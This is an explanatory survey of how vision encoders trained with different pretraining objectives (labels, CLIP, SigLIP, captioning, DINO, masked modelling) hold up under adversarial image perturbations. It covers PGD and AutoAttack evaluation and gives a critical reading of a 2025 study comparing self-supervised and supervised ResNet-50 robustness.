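# Adversarial robustness of vision encoders trained with different pretraining objectives

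## Training objectives and the measurement of worst-case robustness

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called features. Other programs can use these features to name the main object in the picture, answer a question about it, or search a collection for similar pictures. Most current encoders are vision transformers (ViTs), which cut the image into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels on a side, and compute a feature vector for each patch and usually one more for the whole image. Developers train the encoder once, on millions or billions of images, by minimising a loss called the pretraining objective.

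Adversarial robustness is a vision system's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has made a small, deliberate change to the image. Ordinary networks mostly lack it, so a change too faint to notice can alter their answer. The best-established remedy is adversarial training, which takes a lot of computation because new attacks against the network must be computed throughout training. Pretraining objectives differ considerably, which raises the question of whether any of the ordinary ones already produces a robust encoder.

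Encoder robustness matters because many systems share a few encoders. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice of building classification, segmentation, depth estimation, retrieval and question answering on top of a public encoder. If developers leave the encoder's weights unchanged, or "frozen", one pass through the network can serve several tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes that this saves computation on small devices. Sharing encoders also helps attackers, who can download the same weights and prepare attacks on their own computers.

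### The objectives

The oldest recipe uses labels. Each image $x$ comes with a class from a fixed list, and the network outputs a probability $q_\theta(c \mid x)$ for every class $c$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log q_\theta(c \mid x)$$

Here $p(c)$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, or a softened version of that. The loss is small when the network puts high probability on the label people gave the image. The ViT, Swin and ConvNeXt models pretrained on ImageNet-21K (14 million images in about 21,000 classes) were trained this way, as was the much larger ViT-22B.

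Contrastive image-text training drops the fixed list and uses whatever text accompanied the picture on the web. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP this way on 400 million pairs. Take a batch of $N$ pairs, and let $u_i$ be the feature vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ that of its text, both scaled to length 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j}} + \log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{t\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right]$$

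Training teaches the network to match each image in a batch to its own text, and each text to its own image. The product $u_i\cdot v_j$ is a cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1, so the network also learns a scale $t$ that enlarges the differences between these similarities. Radford and colleagues capped $t$ at 100. CLIP, MetaCLIP and Meta's Perception Encoder all use this kind of objective.

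SigLIP changes the arithmetic. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues treat every combination of an image and a text as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,u_i\cdot v_j + b)}}$$

with $z_{ij}=1$ for a true pair and −1 otherwise. The network must say "match" for true pairs and "no match" for all others, without comparing the candidates. The equation as Zhai and colleagues print it has the opposite sign on the bias $b$. Their pseudocode has the sign shown here, as does *BiCLIP* (2026), a later method for adapting such models, and the starting value of $b=-10$ makes sense only this way: an unrelated pair with similarity near zero then starts at a match probability of about 0.000045, close to the true rate of one in 32,768 for a batch of that size.

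Captioning training asks for the words themselves. A decoder reads the encoder's patch features and predicts the caption $y_1,\dots,y_T$ one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cap}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

The captioning loss is low when the decoder gives the correct next word a high probability, based on the image and the preceding words. But the decoder can often guess later words from earlier ones and hardly use the image. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar et al., 2023) addresses this weakness by having the decoder predict all the words at once, from the image alone, on 75% of the training examples. The resulting encoder, CapPa, is the clearest example of captioning pretraining because it learns only from captions. Apple's newer AIMv2 adds a loss on pixels.

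Self-distillation needs no text at all. It uses two copies of the encoder, a student and a teacher, and shows them different crops of the same picture. Each copy ends in a small extra network whose outputs a softmax turns into a probability distribution, $p_s$ for the student and $p_t$ for the teacher:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}} = -\sum_k p_t(k)\,\log p_s(k), \qquad \theta_t \leftarrow m\,\theta_t + (1-m)\,\theta_s$$

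The student learns to reproduce the teacher's output from another view of the image. In the second expression, the teacher's weights $\theta_t$ are a slowly moving average of the student's weights $\theta_s$, with $m$ just below 1. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced this method in the first version of DINO. People now use DINOv2 and DINOv3.

Masked image modelling hides some patches and has the network fill them in from the others. With $M$ for the set of hidden patches, the two usual targets give

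$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pixel}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} = -\sum_{i\in M}\log P_\theta(k_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

MAE uses the first loss and regresses the missing pixels. BEiT uses the second. A separate tokenizer assigns every patch an entry $k_i$ in a fixed visual vocabulary, and the network must predict the correct entry. iBOT uses a third target, the distribution that a self-distillation teacher computes for the hidden patch.

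The best recent encoders are rarely trained with only one loss. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) combines the DINO loss on whole images, the iBOT loss on hidden patches, and a small term (KoLeo) that spreads the features of a batch apart. Siméoni and colleagues keep this mixture for DINOv3, with a weight of 0.1 on KoLeo, and late in training add "Gram anchoring", which keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint. Among image-text methods, *CoCa* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sums a contrastive and a captioning loss. *Multimodal Autoregressive Pre-training of Large Vision Encoders* (Fini, Shukor and colleagues, 2024) introduces AIMv2, which is trained to minimise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$, where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$ is a squared error on image patches that the decoder predicts in sequence.

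SigLIP 2 combines the most objectives, with four losses. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) start with the sigmoid loss and an equally weighted decoder loss, which trains a decoder to write captions and link phrases to image regions. At 80% of training they add self-distillation, with eight partial views for the student and one full view for the teacher, and masked prediction, with half of the student's patches hidden. The recipe also varies within the family. The two smallest models finish with 4 billion further examples under the sigmoid loss alone, and the adaptation stage of the "NaFlex" variants, which accept images in their native proportions, omits both self-supervised losses. Attributing the behaviour of "SigLIP 2" to one objective therefore requires specifying both the checkpoint and the loss.

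Encoders trained with different objectives now reach similar accuracy on unaltered images. Fini and colleagues froze a range of encoders and trained the same kind of small classifier on each for ImageNet-1k, the standard 1,000-class benchmark. A large SigLIP reached 87.3%, the largest DINOv2 87.2%, an AIMv2 of intermediate size 87.5%, and OpenAI's CLIP 85.7%, while an MAE with two billion parameters trailed at 82.2%. These figures cannot be used to rank the objectives because the encoders also differ in size and training data, but accuracy is high enough to leave plenty of room for a difference in robustness, if one exists.

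### The threat model and the budget

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The usual one for images is generous on knowledge and strict on change. The attacker wants any wrong answer and has the weights and gradients of the whole system (a white-box attack), but may move each pixel value by no more than a budget $\varepsilon$. Write $h$ for the complete path from image to answer and $y$ for the correct label. The attacker then looks for

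$$x^{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x'}\ \mathcal{L}(h(x'), y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

where the norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is simply the largest change to any single value.

Digital images store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 4/255, an attacker can change every value in the image by up to four levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 116 to 124, while a value of 2 can only become 0 to 6 because values cannot be negative. Few people would notice such a change in a photograph, even though a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values that the attacker can change.

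An attack can raise a network's loss far more than random noise of the same strength, largely because an image has so many pixel values. A 224 × 224 RGB image has 150,528. Suppose, as a simplification, that the loss responds linearly to small changes and that every pixel value has a gradient of the same size $g$. An attacker who moves every value by 4/255 in the harmful direction raises the loss by $150{,}528 \times g \times 4/255$, or about $2{,}361\,g$. Random noise that moves every value by the same amount typically changes the loss by only about $6\,g$, because the harmful and harmless changes mostly cancel. The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of values, here 388. A network can therefore withstand noise that is more visible than the attack and still fail under the attack, so resistance to noise is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker.

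Papers in this field use "robustness" both for performance across different kinds of images and for resistance to attacks. Oquab and colleagues' subtitle, "Learning Robust Visual Features without Supervision", refers to features that work across kinds of images and tasks. Radford and colleagues' finding that CLIP is more robust than ImageNet classifiers of equal accuracy likewise refers to new kinds of images. Neither claim concerns adversarial attacks. Pulfer and colleagues use "robustness" for resistance to distortions such as blur and compression, and "security" for resistance to attacks. They found that a small frozen DINOv2 with classification and segmentation heads was robust but not secure by these definitions. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, distinguish natural from adversarial robustness and report a trade-off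 between them within a given architecture.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly after the attack. Ideally it would count the images for which no permitted change produces an error:

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x')=y_i \ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x_i\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\big]$$

Nobody can check every perturbed image $x'$ for a large network, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images that the network still classifies correctly. This share is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that causes an error.

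The pretraining losses above average over images, and some also average over random crops and masks, but none contains a maximum over perturbations. Adversarial training instead minimises the average of the worst loss that the attack can find around each image.

### PGD, AutoAttack and the cost of a weak attack

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues introduced in its standard form in 2018. Starting from the original image, or from a random point within the budget, it repeats

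$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(h(x^{(k)}), y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising each pixel value would raise the loss. The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so every value moves by the full step $\alpha$. The operation $\Pi$ then clips each value to the range from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$ and to the valid range for an image.

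This worked example uses $\varepsilon = 4/255$ and $\alpha = 2\varepsilon/3$, the step size that Liu and colleagues use in their adversarial training. The step is 2.67 pixel levels. The table tracks three pixel values, with made-up gradient signs.

| Original value | Sign at step 1 | After step 1 | Sign at step 2 | Before clipping | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | + | 122.67 | + | 125.33 | 124 |
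| 200 | − | 197.33 | + | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | − | 0 | − | −2.67 | 0 |

The first value runs into the budget at 124. The third hits black on the first step and stays there. The second is the interesting one: after the whole image has moved, the gradient at that pixel has changed sign, and the attack takes its first move back. A one-step attack cannot do this. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$, leaves that pixel at 196 and stops. (The fractions disappear when the attacker saves the picture. Rounding to whole levels keeps it within the budget, because the budget is itself a whole number of levels.)

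PGD still depends on the number of steps, the step size and the loss being maximized, so "PGD" in a results table can refer to quite different attacks. Liu and colleagues monitor training with ten steps of size 1/255 but evaluate finished models with 100 steps. Pulfer and colleagues take 50 steps using the similarity between features as the loss, and their algorithm as printed uses the raw gradient instead of its sign.

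Cross-entropy loss can also make a vulnerable network look robust. Its gradient with respect to the score of class $j$ is $q_j$ for a wrong class and $q_j - 1$ for the right one, where $q_j$ is the probability the network gives class $j$. If the network gives the right class a probability of nearly 1, all of these values are nearly zero, and rounding errors can obscure the direction the attack needs. A large scale factor easily causes this. At CLIP's cap of 100, a lead of 0.2 in cosine similarity becomes a lead of 20 in the scores, and the runner-up class gets a probability of about two in a billion.

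AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes most of these choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that reduce their step size when progress stalls. One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a ratio of score differences that stays the same when all scores are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and checks their effect on the output scores. It uses no gradients, so it can succeed where they are useless.

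Liu and colleagues' results on adversarially trained classifiers show how much this matters. The figures are percentages of correct answers at 4/255 on 1,000 random ImageNet images.

| Classifier | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 44.5 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 67.0 | 51.6 | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 from RobustBench | 70.2 | 51.1 | 45.2 | 41.7 |
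| XCiT-L from RobustBench | 75.8 | 55.7 | 57.1 | 49.6 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 65.9 | 63.9 | 62.3 |

The one-step attack overstates the ResNet-50's robust accuracy by ten points. PGD's overstatement varies by network. The denoising network's accuracy is almost eight points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack, while Swin-L's is less than two points higher. These differences can change rankings. The denoising network leads the Wide-ResNet by 3.6 points under PGD but trails it by 0.7 under AutoAttack, and that 0.7-point gap means little on 1,000 images, where the standard error of a single figure is about 1.5 points. XCiT-L lost less accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM, so something went wrong with the PGD attack in that run. Without the last column, a reader would have attributed the result to the network's robustness.

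These networks had real robustness, which a weak attack exaggerated. If an encoder was trained without adversarial training, all of its reported robustness could be an artifact of the weak attack.

### Why an encoder needs a readout

Measuring robust accuracy requires counting wrong answers, but an encoder outputs only a feature vector. A readout $g$ must turn the features from the encoder $f$ into an answer. The system under attack is therefore $h(x) = g(f(x))$, and its robust accuracy measures the encoder and readout together.

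One can attack the encoder alone, by pushing $f(x')$ as far as possible from $f(x)$. This is an embedding-space attack, and it is useful when the attacker does not know the task. But distance in feature space has no fixed exchange rate into errors. With a linear readout that scores class $c$ as $w_c\cdot z$, a shift $\delta$ in the features $z$ makes class $c$ overtake the correct class $y$ only if

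$$(w_c - w_y)\cdot\delta > (w_y - w_c)\cdot z$$

The right-hand side is the margin of the correct class. A small shift along $w_c - w_y$ may change this decision, but even a large shift at right angles to it has no effect. Two readouts on the same encoder have different vectors $w$, so one can misclassify an attacked image that the other classifies correctly.

The readouts in use differ in how much training they add:

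- Text matching. The text encoder embeds a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for every class, and the class with the highest similarity to the image wins. This needs no labelled images, which is why people call it zero-shot classification. *BiCLIP* gives the usual probability as a softmax over the similarity scores, $P(c\mid x)=e^{s_c}/\sum_l e^{s_l}$; SigLIP's bias $b$ is the same for every class and cancels. Encoders without a text partner can acquire one through locked-image tuning (LiT), which trains a text encoder to fit a frozen image encoder.
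- Nearest neighbours. The system gives the image the label of the most similar training images. Image retrieval works on the same principle and returns the images themselves.
- Linear probe. One linear layer, trained on labelled examples with the encoder frozen. Some researchers use a full training set and others ten images per class.
- Small non-linear heads. These are a multilayer perceptron, or an attention-pooling head (also "attentive probe") that learns which patches to weigh. Yu and colleagues prefer the second because a linear layer, in their view, struggles to measure the quality of the features.
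- Dense heads. A layer on the individual patch features that outlines objects or estimates depth at each point.
- Class-name scoring. A captioning model computes how likely each class name is as a caption and takes the likeliest. It has to repeat the computation for every class and every new image. Public SigLIP 2 models do not permit it, since the release leaves out the decoder.
- Fine-tuning. Training continues on the labelled task with the encoder's own weights free to move.
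- Language model. An adapter passes the patch features to a language model, which answers in text. The CapPa experiments of Tschannen and colleagues included a frozen GPT-2 in this role, and systems that discuss images in conversation follow the same plan with far larger models.

Fine-tuning changes the pretrained encoder, so a fine-tuned model's resistance or vulnerability to an attack may come from the last few epochs of training on labels rather than the pretraining objective. This complicates comparisons involving masked image modelling. Oquab and colleagues note that MAE's features require supervised fine-tuning, while their own work frozen. The two kinds of encoder are therefore often compared under different readouts, which affects the results.

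### A standard for meaningful robustness

A workable standard is that an encoder with a given readout has meaningful robustness if its robust accuracy stays well above chance at $\varepsilon = 4/255$ under AutoAttack or an equally strong attack. AutoAttack needs a fixed set of class scores, which a language model that answers in free text does not supply, so researchers testing such a model have to build their own long white-box attack.

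Chance is the right baseline for robust accuracy because a classifier can reach it without looking at the image. An attack cannot change the output of a classifier that always answers "goldfish", which scores 0.1% on a balanced test of 1,000 classes and 10% on a balanced test of ten. A robust accuracy of 12% is therefore meaningful on ImageNet but means almost nothing on a ten-class set. Ordinary classifiers can fall below chance, even to zero, because the attacker picks a different wrong answer for each image. What counts as "well above" chance is a matter of judgment. The adversarially trained classifiers in the table, at 34 to 62%, give a sense of scale. An encoder that keeps 2 or 3% shows a measurable effect but would not protect a system in practice.

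The 4/255 limit is a common convention and was not derived from a theory of vision. It is small enough that the correct label clearly stays the same, and large enough to defeat defences that only slightly blunt the gradient. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for adversarially trained models, uses it for ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues both train and report results at it. Researchers working on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, generally allow 8/255. The ImageNet limit is smaller per pixel value but allows a larger total change, because a 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values. The maximum change, measured as Euclidean length, is about 6.1 for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

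Testing at a single budget can still mislead. Liu and colleagues trace a public disagreement over whether transformers are more robust than convolutional networks to studies that used different budgets. In their own tests, the denoising ResNet-152, which was trained against perturbations of 16/255, is less robust than a plainer adversarially trained ResNet-152 at 4/255 but more robust at 8/255. They recommend plotting accuracy against the budget. The low end of that curve is useful for encoders without adversarial training, because two of them may both score zero at 4/255 and still differ at 1/255. Such a difference is informative about the objectives, though it does not meet the standard. Image size also matters, since at the same 4/255 an attacker can alter more than five times as many values in the input to a SigLIP 2 model at 512 by 512 pixels as at 224 by 224.

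## The view that self-supervised encoders are more robust than supervised ones

Some people think training with labels makes encoders less robust, so they expect self-supervised encoders to resist attacks better than supervised ones. Self-supervised objectives use only the images themselves. They include self-distillation, masked image modelling, and contrastive learning between two altered views of one picture, which works like CLIP's loss with a second view in place of the text. Supporters of this view offer an argument for why self-supervised encoders should be more robust and a large experiment on ImageNet.

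### Fragile features and the labels that reward them

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) supplied the premise for this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that image datasets contain patterns that predict the label well but are brittle and make no sense to people. A network trained for accuracy learns to use these patterns, and an attacker who can change every pixel slightly can overwrite them.

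The definitions are simplest with two classes, labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the image. It is useful if the first inequality below holds for some positive $\rho$, and robustly useful if the second also holds for some $\gamma$ of at least zero:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

The set $\Delta$ contains the changes the attacker may make, and the infimum gives the worst case for each image. Suppose a feature agrees with the label by 0.3 on average, and the attacker can push it by 0.5 in either direction. The feature is useful but non-robust, because its average agreement under attack is −0.2 and a network would then do better without it.

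A supervised loss rewards the network for learning any feature, however faint, that predicts the label. Training an encoder to match two crops of a photograph does not directly reward it for predicting "beagle", so it may be less likely to learn the faint patterns that happen to go with beagles.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful without labels. They adjusted images until a trained supervised network's internal features matched those of a chosen training picture. With an ordinary network, the resulting images carry the picture's non-robust features but look like noise or the starting image. With an adversarially trained network, the images have recognisable shapes. Li and colleagues then trained new models on each kind of image with labels, with SimCLR (contrastive learning between views), with MAE,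 and as a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise. They fitted a linear probe to each model and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches when trained on ordinary images.

Non-robust features were much less useful when models were trained without labels. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, the supervised network trained on non-robust images kept 64.5% of its usual accuracy, while the diffusion model kept 14.1%. On CIFAR-10, SimCLR kept 43.3% of its usual accuracy with the non-robust images and 79.1% with the robust ones. Attacks on the contrastive loss also transferred poorly to classification. When Li and colleagues maximised the contrastive loss, classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas attacking the classification loss directly reduced it to 0.8%.

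This is not enough reason to expect robustness, though, because these are the fragile features of *supervised* networks, and an attacker with the weights of a self-supervised encoder can attack it without them. Li and colleagues repeated the procedure with a contrastive network as the source. A contrastive encoder trained on the resulting images reached 60.0% accuracy, while a supervised network reached 18.7% and MAE 10.1%. Contrastive encoders therefore also have many fragile features, which differ from those of supervised networks.

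Removing the supervised network's fragile features from the training data did not help much either. Li and colleagues trained all four kinds of model on CIFAR-10 images built from a robust supervised network, then ran AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 4/255. The supervised classifier's accuracy fell to 3.5% and that of the worst of the four methods to 0.2%, both below the 10% expected from guessing. They conclude that the data cannot be the only source of the vulnerability. Their evidence supports a narrower prediction, that attack images made for a supervised network will often fail against a self-supervised one. This prediction does not cover attacks made directly on the self-supervised encoder.

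### Seven self-supervised networks and one supervised

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) ran adversarial attacks on self-supervised encoders. They cite Li and colleagues' finding as a reason to suspect that self-supervised features differ fundamentally from supervised ones, and they criticize earlier studies for mostly using small datasets and a couple of attacks.

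Their comparison holds a good deal constant. All eight networks are ResNet-50s, a standard 50-layer convolutional design, with 23.5 million parameters before the classifier. All eight learned from the same 1.28 million ImageNet images, and only the supervised one used the labels. The readout is a single linear layer in every case. The seven self-supervised methods cover most of the ways to train on pairs of views:

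- MoCo v3 and SimCLR are contrastive.
- BYOL and DINO use self-distillation.
- SwAV assigns the two views to clusters and asks for matching assignments.
- Barlow Twins and VICReg make the views agree while keeping the different features uncorrelated.

None of them fills in missing pixels or uses text. Çağatan and colleagues ran 18 attack configurations that compute a new perturbation for each image and 16 that add one universal perturbation to every image, then took an unweighted mean. All figures here are accuracy percentages, except those in the last column, which gives the percentage of its original accuracy that the network lost.

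| Encoder | No attack | Mean, per-image attacks | Mean, universal attacks | Mean, all attacks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.6 | 34.0 | 47.8 | 40.5 | 46% |
| BYOL | 74.6 | 32.9 | 45.8 | 38.9 | 48% |
| VICReg | 71.3 | 33.1 | 41.3 | 37.0 | 48% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2 | 33.1 | 40.2 | 36.5 | 49% |
| Supervised | 76.1 | 31.4 | 38.0 | 34.5 | 55% |
| DINO | 75.3 | 27.3 | 41.9 | 34.2 | 55% |
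| SwAV | 75.3 | 27.9 | 37.8 | 32.6 | 57% |
| SimCLR | 68.9 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 32.1 | 53% |

The strongest evidence for this view comes from MoCo v3. It outperforms the supervised network under 26 of the 34 attacks, matches it under two and does worse under six, although it scores 1.6 points lower on unaltered images. Çağatan and colleagues also report that the advantage holds for linear probes on other classification datasets, but narrows after fine-tuning and mostly disappears in segmentation and detection.

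The paper's introduction says that self-supervised models "consistently" show greater robustness on ImageNet, while its conclusion says only that they tend to. The table supports at most the weaker claim. DINO, SwAV and SimCLR all have a lower overall mean than the supervised network, and under per-image attacks they trail it by 3.5 to 4.8 points. MoCo v3 ranks highest and SimCLR lowest, although both use a contrastive objective. The gap between them is 8.4 points, larger than the 6.0 points between MoCo v3 and the supervised network, so whether an encoder is self-supervised is a poor predictor of its robustness.

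The relative drop in accuracy favors SimCLR (53%, against 55% for the supervised network) because SimCLR starts with lower accuracy. Its average accuracy under attack is also lower than the supervised network's. A classifier that gives every image the same label would have a relative drop of zero.

Oddly, two of the four leaders, Barlow Twins and VICReg, agree to within 0.05 points under 16 of the 18 per-image attacks but differ by as much as 30 points under one of the universal attacks. Separately trained networks would seldom agree so closely. Whatever the cause, it seems safer to count their per-image results as one piece of evidence than as two.

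### The size of the budgets

Çağatan and colleagues list the pixel budgets for FGSM and PGD as 0.25 and 1, without a unit. The unit is almost certainly 1/255.

If pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the budget were 1, the attacker could replace any picture with any other, and FGSM would set practically every value to 0 or 1. It would then be very hard to explain how the supervised network still classifies 12.2% of images correctly under FGSM at that setting. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy's *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* names Torchattacks as the software for the per-image attacks, and the sample code in *adversarial attacks pytorch*, an online description of that library, specifies a PGD budget as 8/255.

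Another of their attacks, a version of PGD that limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5, provides a check. In a 224 by 224 image, moving every value by 0.25/255 makes a change of length 0.38, and moving every value by 1/255 makes one of length 1.52. The Euclidean attack should therefore do more damage than the 0.25/255 attack and less than the 1/255 attack. The results fit this, with MoCo v3 keeping 42.4% at 0.25/255, 4.8% under the Euclidean attack and 1.1% at 1/255.

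The smaller budget, 0.25/255, is a sixteenth of the usual 4/255, and the larger, 1/255, is a quarter of it. An ordinary image file cannot store the smaller change, because saving the picture rounds a pixel value of 120.25 back to 120 and removes the attack. Results at 0.25/255 are best read as a measure of the encoder's sensitivity, since nobody could deliver that attack in a JPEG or PNG.

### The results attack by attack

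| Encoder | PGD, 0.25/255 | PGD, 1/255 | C&W | Square | SPSA | OnePixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 42.39 | 1.06 | 0.02 | 3.15 | 69.93 | 72.64 |
| BYOL | 39.63 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 2.62 | 69.59 | 72.50 |
| VICReg | 42.41 | 1.50 | 0.19 | 4.49 | 66.63 | 69.38 |
| Barlow Twins | 42.38 | 1.48 | 0.18 | 4.44 | 66.59 | 69.34 |
| Supervised | 35.26 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 69.48 | 73.27 |
| DINO | 25.65 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.30 | 68.11 | 72.83 |
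| SwAV | 26.48 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 1.99 | 68.61 | 72.73 |
| SimCLR | 26.60 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.22 | 63.01 | 66.47 |

Both PGD columns use 20 steps. Every encoder loses nearly all its remaining accuracy when the perturbation limit rises from 0.25/255 to 1/255. At 1/255, MoCo v3 is almost three times as accurate as the supervised network, but the accuracies are only 1.06% and 0.37%. With 40 steps they fall to 0.82% and 0.28%, and the highest of the eight encoders is VICReg at 1.20%.

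Çağatan and colleagues did not run PGD at 4/255, but their results at 1/255 set an upper limit there. Every change allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so true robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows. None of these eight systems can therefore have true robust accuracy above 1.20% at the standard 4/255 budget.

C&W, the attack of Carlini and Wagner, leaves at most 0.19% accuracy, and the related attack EADEN leaves zero for all eight. Both attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error instead of staying within a fixed budget, and Çağatan and colleagues list budgets only for FGSM and PGD. The results therefore show that C&W and EADEN found errors for essentially every image, but not how large the changes had to be. The PGD column at 1/255 is better evidence.

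Even the figures at 0.25/255 probably overstate robustness. One step of FGSM with that budget leaves SimCLR with 24.3% accuracy, less than the 26.6% it keeps under 20 steps of PGD, and the same reversal occurs for BYOL, DINO and SwAV. A longer attack should do at least as much damage as a single step, and when it does less, the step size is usually badly set. Çağatan and colleagues do not give the step size they used, but the library's sample code uses 2/255, which is eight times this budget and would move each pixel from one limit to the other. They did not run AutoAttack.

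### Why the average is misleading

Most of MoCo v3's headline figure of 40.5% comes from attacks that barely work. It measures something different from the 34.1% that Liu and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept under AutoAttack at 4/255, so the two numbers don't show that MoCo v3 is the more robust model without adversarial training.

OnePixel changes a single pixel. It lowers MoCo v3's accuracy by 1.9 points and leaves the eight encoders in the same order as their accuracy on unaltered images, so it is nearly a repeat measurement of ordinary accuracy. SPSA estimates the gradient by trying random changes, which is useful when the attacker cannot see the weights and a handicap when they can. It has little effect here, reducing MoCo v3's accuracy from 74.6% to 69.9%. TAP tries to make perturbations that also work on other networks, and it reduces MoCo v3's accuracy to 73.7%.

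The five mildest per-image attacks for MoCo v3 (these three, plus Jitter and TI-FGSM) account for more than half of its per-image mean. Without them, its mean falls from 34.0% to 21.0%, and the supervised network's falls from 31.4% to 17.6%. Adding ten more copies of OnePixel to the list would raise MoCo v3's mean to about 48% without any change to the network.

The difficulty is more basic than a badly chosen list. Let $s_{ik}$ be 1 if the system classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $k$, and 0 if it does not. For $n$ images and $m$ attacks,

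$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\min_k s_{ik}\;\le\;\min_k\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ik}\;\le\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_k\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s_{ik}$$

The left side is the share of images classified correctly under every attack, which is how AutoAttack computes robust accuracy. The middle is accuracy under the most damaging attack, and the right side is the mean that Çağatan and colleagues report. If all the attacks respect the same budget, true robust accuracy is no higher than the left side, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

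Their six FGSM and PGD runs with a per-pixel limit make a fair example because they all stay within 1/255. Across the six, MoCo v3 averages 24.2% accuracy and the supervised network 20.4%. Under the most damaging attack, accuracy falls to 0.82% for MoCo v3 and 0.28% for the supervised network. MoCo v3's lead shrinks from 3.8 points to about half a point, and an attacker who chooses that attack defeats both networks almost every time.

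A mean over attacks could still be informative about an attack chosen at random from the list, or about sensitivity in general. But the weights would then matter, and here they depend on how many variants of each method happened to be included. Nine of the 16 universal attacks are variants of three methods.

### Where a difference remains

The lead of MoCo v3 and BYOL over the supervised network at 0.25/255 looks real. They keep 42.4% and 39.6% under 20 steps of PGD, against 35.3% for the supervised network, and FGSM at the same budget ranks the three in the same order. But DINO, SwAV and SimCLR are about nine points below the supervised network under PGD, so the absence of labels does not by itself explain the lead. The comparison also includes only one supervised checkpoint. Since the seven self-supervised recipes range from 26% to 42%, other supervised recipes might well fall on either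 side of 35%.

Newer self-supervised encoders show the same collapse. In tests by Çağatan and colleagues, the accuracy of a mid-sized DINOv2 transformer fell from 84.4% without an attack to 48.5% at a perturbation size of 0.25/255 and 0.75% at 1/255. They warn against comparing it directly with the older networks, because DINOv2 was trained on over 140 million images and its smaller versions are distilled from the largest one.

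Universal perturbations account for about 4.6 of the 6.0 points of MoCo v3's overall advantage. The clearest example is SSP, which uses no labels and searches for a single pattern that distorts the network's internal features as much as possible. Under SSP, the supervised network's accuracy is 9.4% and MoCo v3's is 48.6%. All seven self-supervised encoders outperform the supervised one under only two of the 34 attacks, SSP and Square, and under Square all the accuracies are below 5%.

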